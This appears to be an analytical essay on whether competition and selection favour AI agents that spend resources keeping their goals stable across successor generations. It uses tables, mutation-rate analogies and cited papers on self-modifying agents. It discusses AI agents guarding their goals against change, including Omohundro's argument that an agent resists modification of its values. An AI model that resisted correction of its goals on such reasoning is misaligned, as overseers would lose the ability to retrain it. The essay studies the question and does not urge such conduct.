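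Selection has its effect even if no agent works this out. Suppose many lineages start out wanting forests and have equal resources, but spend different shares on checks. After 50 generations, the forest-wanting agents in a lineage that spends 4.6% hold about seven times as many resources as those in a lineage that spends 10%, and about 2,400 times as many as those in a lineage that never checks.

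The best level moves as checking gets cheaper.

| Price of a given check, compared with the example | Best spending on checks | Resources still lost to drift | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Five times as high | 6.9% | 10% | 16.9% |
| The same | 4.6% | 2% | 6.6% |
| A tenth | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| A hundredth | 0.14% | 0.02% | 0.16% |

If each check took ten times as many resources, even the first wouldn't be worth making. As checks take fewer resources, the total used for checking rises and then falls, while the remaining drift shrinks in proportion to the resources needed per check. At 2% drift per generation, half of a lineage's resources have passed to other goals after 34 generations, compared with about 3,500 generations at 0.02%.

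Some drift will nearly always be worth accepting if preventing the last bit of it takes any resources. The essay's conclusion is therefore easy to accept, but it leaves open what matters to A, which is how much drift to accept. That depends on the resources needed for checking, which the proponent and the early critic disagreed about.

### Evidence from organisms and societies

Biologists have considered a similar balance for mutation. According to *Optimal Mutation Rates in Dynamic Environments*, an organism can lower its error rate only with more complex proofreading and repair, which use energy. Selection might then favor a rate at which the burden of further accuracy equals the harm from further mutations. But the paper notes that there is little experimental evidence that such a balance determines mutation rates.

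Mutation also brings a benefit in biology that drift doesn't bring A. According to *Viral Evolution Under Physical Constraints* (2025), raising a virus's mutation rate at first makes it fitter, because variants can evade immune systems and adapt to new hosts. Beyond a threshold, harmful mutations accumulate and fitness falls sharply. Viruses are a better model of B than of A because a virus has no goals to lose, so a very different descendant that spreads is a success.

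Complicated goals probably need more accurate copying than simple ones. *Optimal Mutation Rates on Static Fitness Landscapes* finds that longer genomes need more accurate copying for a population to reach fitter types as fast as possible. Similarly, if a goal has 100 parts and each has a 99.9% chance of surviving a succession, the whole goal has a 90% chance. With 1,000 parts, it has a 37% chance.

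A goal that tolerates errors can be passed on less accurately. Harris describes "survival of the flattest" in biology, where organisms on a low, broad plateau of fitness outcompete those on a tall, narrow peak because their mutated offspring still do fairly well. In his simple model, with two heritable traits and mutations about as large as the peak is wide, a plateau half as high but ten times as wide has a long-run growth factor of about 0.45, against 0.38 for the peak (on a scale where the peak's height is 1). Similarly, a wish for any woodland might survive errors that would ruin a wish for one kind of oak forest. Harris warns that the model assumes random, reversible mutations, which self-designing AI systems wouldn't have.

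The proponent also pointed to human societies. Authoritarian governments restrict speech to keep values fixed, yet the most powerful societies today aren't the ones that restrict it most. The critic called the analogy contrived. Human values are partly innate, and people tend to flee authoritarian countries if they can. Such countries may therefore do badly because their citizens dislike living there, which wouldn't handicap an AI lineage whose members all wanted the same thing.

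Another commenter gave the human body as an example of selection held in check. Its tens of trillions of cells cooperate, even though a cell that multiplied selfishly would at first outgrow its neighbours. But a body has to suppress such cells only for a lifetime, and its children begin again from single cells. A lineage of agents that kept returning to a stored original would get some of the same protection.

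### Stable agents and particular goals

The 4.6% in the example is the best level for agents that want forests, because the calculation treats every successor with other goals as a loss. If we count all of a lineage's descendants, whatever their goals, the best level is zero. "Selection works against stable goals" can therefore mean either that agents that preserve their goals become less common or that a particular set of goals becomes less common.

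Agents that preserve their goals may hold a shrinking share of resources as a type, while one group of them still has more than any other group with common goals. Suppose A, which wants forests, spends 4.6% of its resources on checks and B spends nothing. After 20 generations, the agents that still want forests have only 26% as many resources as B's whole lineage. But if a fifth of the resources in B's lineage pass to new goals each generation, the agents that share the goals of B's first successor have only about 1% of that lineage's resources, less than a twentieth of what the forest group has. The forest group keeps shrinking relative to B's lineage as a whole, but its lead over any group that shares one of B's early goals keeps widening.

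Being the largest bloc could help A, because its members can act together without bargaining over goals. It could also make them a target, since Tomasik notes that countries often band together against an increasingly dominant power, although they sometimes join it instead. He adds that people with similar values tend to live near each other, so a war can destroy one set of values much more than others.

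B's goals might not scatter, however, because successors in B's lineage that happen to want growth will outgrow those that happen to want leisure. A theorem by Harris shows how such an advantage can accumulate. If fitness is bounded and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of exact copies of itself, fitness in the population converges to the highest level that its designs can reach. Without that chance of faithful copying, fitness needn't rise at all. A wish for growth could therefore become stable even in a lineage where nobody checks for it, because a successor that loses the wish grows slowly and so loses its influence. Competition doesn't preserve a wish for forests in this way.

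Indifferent lineages can also produce new stable agents, because B's unchecked successors want all sorts of things and some will want something specific enough to protect. Suppose 0.1% of the indifferent agents' resources pass to such successors each generation, and the new agents lose 1% of their growth each generation to perfect checks. The share held by goal-preserving agents settles at 0.1% ÷ 1%, or 10%. If the rate at which indifferent agents turned into stable ones were higher than that 1% loss, stable agents would eventually take over, like the golf ball falling into the hole in Tomasik's comparison. Goal preservation would survive in both cases, but the wish for forests might not, since the new stable agents could want anything.

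The proponent argued that a less extreme outcome is possible because an agent's environment consists mostly of other agents. Several arrangements could then be stable, and the one that lasts may depend on the starting conditions. People, for example, still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. Someone who wants to influence the future could therefore expect many of their values to survive without being able to say which.

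### Where indifferent agents come from

All this assumes that agents like B exist, and the critic questioned who would build one. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would avoid creating a successor whose only goal is to spread, since it would have no use for one. The critic allowed that the AI might accept some damage to its goals in a race, but only early on and rarely. The critic also conceded that a pure self-replicator might win if people happened to build it at about the same time as other AI systems.

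The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the same case with an example that Tomasik quotes. An agent that loves books would want to prevent an arsonist from changing it so that it enjoys burning them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. They found that being able to modify itself does an agent no harm if, and only if, it foresees the consequences of a change and judges them by its current goals. An agent that judged a future by the goals it would have by then might switch to goals that are easier to achieve.

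Agents can also become less stable without wanting to. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that an agent's alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself if it optimises imperfectly, but not if it merely lacks knowledge. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests that learning may undermine a goal. A system with a better model of the world may discover that its goal was never well defined, or may understand the goal and disregard it, as people do when they use contraception. If A's successor concluded that no clear line separates a forest from a park, A's checks might not have prepared it for the problem.

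People still do most of the selecting among AI systems, so selection doesn't require an AI that wants indifferent successors. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) maps its evolutionary model onto current practice. Developers train new models from old ones, which provides inheritance, and change the data and training objectives, which provides variation. Models with high benchmark scores attract more users and funding, and so have more descendants.

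The proponent replied to the critic that selection doesn't need a pure self-replicator, only agents that differ in how well they spread. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the same condition for natural selection in general, that variants propagate at different rates. Suppose two lineages both want to keep their goals, but one spends 5% of its growth on checks and the other 4%. After 100 generations, the more careful one has about 35% of the other's resources.

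This reply seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument did. Among lineages that all check, selection can't push care below the lowest level present unless something produces a less careful agent. Drift might produce one. *The Point of No Return* (2022) notes that mutation rates themselves evolve, and that a society's readiness to change its beliefs is part of its culture. A successor could therefore inherit A's wish for forests but slightly less of its caution, and pass on even less.

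Two things limit how far selection can favor careless lineages. A very careless lineage soon stops wanting forests, so among agents that want forests, selection stops near the best level of checking. If checking takes so few resources that every lineage uses between 0.1% and 0.2% on it, the most careless lineage gains at most 0.1% a generation on the most careful. At that rate, the ratio of the most careful lineage's share to the most careless lineage's takes nearly 700 generations to halve.

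B's goals are consistent, so competition against agents with inconsistent goals would not select against B. This weakens the argument some people make that competition favours goal preservation because agents without consistent goals waste resources and agents with consistent goals will want to protect them.

### New frontiers

In an appendix labelled speculation, the proponent conjectures that the best level of goal stability is lower near a "boundary", a place where agents can reach resources or ideas that nobody has exploited yet, such as an empty solar system or a new family of computer chips. Agents can multiply where resources are plentiful, so those that grab them quickly gain most, whereas the average agent can only replace itself where everything has an owner. An unfamiliar boundary adds a second pressure, because new kinds of minds are harder to check and their successors may find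 it harder to coordinate.

In the example, both effects increase the loss from a check. A one-month delay lost A about 7% when resources doubled every ten months, but would lose it only 0.7% if they doubled every hundred months. If a new architecture makes the check take three months, the loss in the fast-growing region rises to 19%. The best level then moves up the table, towards more drift.

The conjecture that selection works against stable goals is more convincing when preserving goals causes delay than when it requires inspection. A fixed inspection cost becomes easier to afford when resources grow quickly, so rapid growth could favour more checking where agents can spend money instead of time.

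How long the pressure lasts depends on how many boundaries there are. The essay suggests that the boundaries are nested, since territory that one kind of agent has barely used may look wide open to a more sophisticated kind. It also suggests that there could be enough new ideas and places to favour imperfect stability for what the agents would experience as a very long time. This is a guess about how much remains to be discovered, which neither side of the argument has a way to estimate.

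Better models of the world might make goals steadier, because agents would no longer have to revise their goals after learning that they were wrong about the world. The proponent replied that competition also works against perfect models. If an agent keeps improving a model that is already good enough, a rival takes resources in the meantime. Near a boundary, both the model and the goals that depend on it would stay rough.

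### Verdicts by cost and length of competition

The table assumes that an indifferent rival is always present, both lineages grow exponentially, and A's checks give it no other advantage. "Many" means hundreds or thousands of generations. The verdicts concern the resources of A's lineage. For its original goals to last as well, the chances of losing them must also add up to a finite total.

| A's cost | Few generations | Many generations | Endless competition |
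|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | A loses share once. A large cost can do more damage than any other pattern. | A's share is the same as after a few generations. | A survives with its reduced share. |
| Shrinking | A loses ground fastest here, because the early checks cost most. | A's share levels off or keeps falling slowly. | A survives if the costs have a finite sum. Otherwise its share falls towards zero. |
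| Constant | A cost of 1% hardly matters, but one of 10% halves A's relative size in seven generations. | A becomes a small minority at 1% and practically vanishes at 10%. | A's share falls to zero, though indifferent lineages may produce new stable agents with other goals. |
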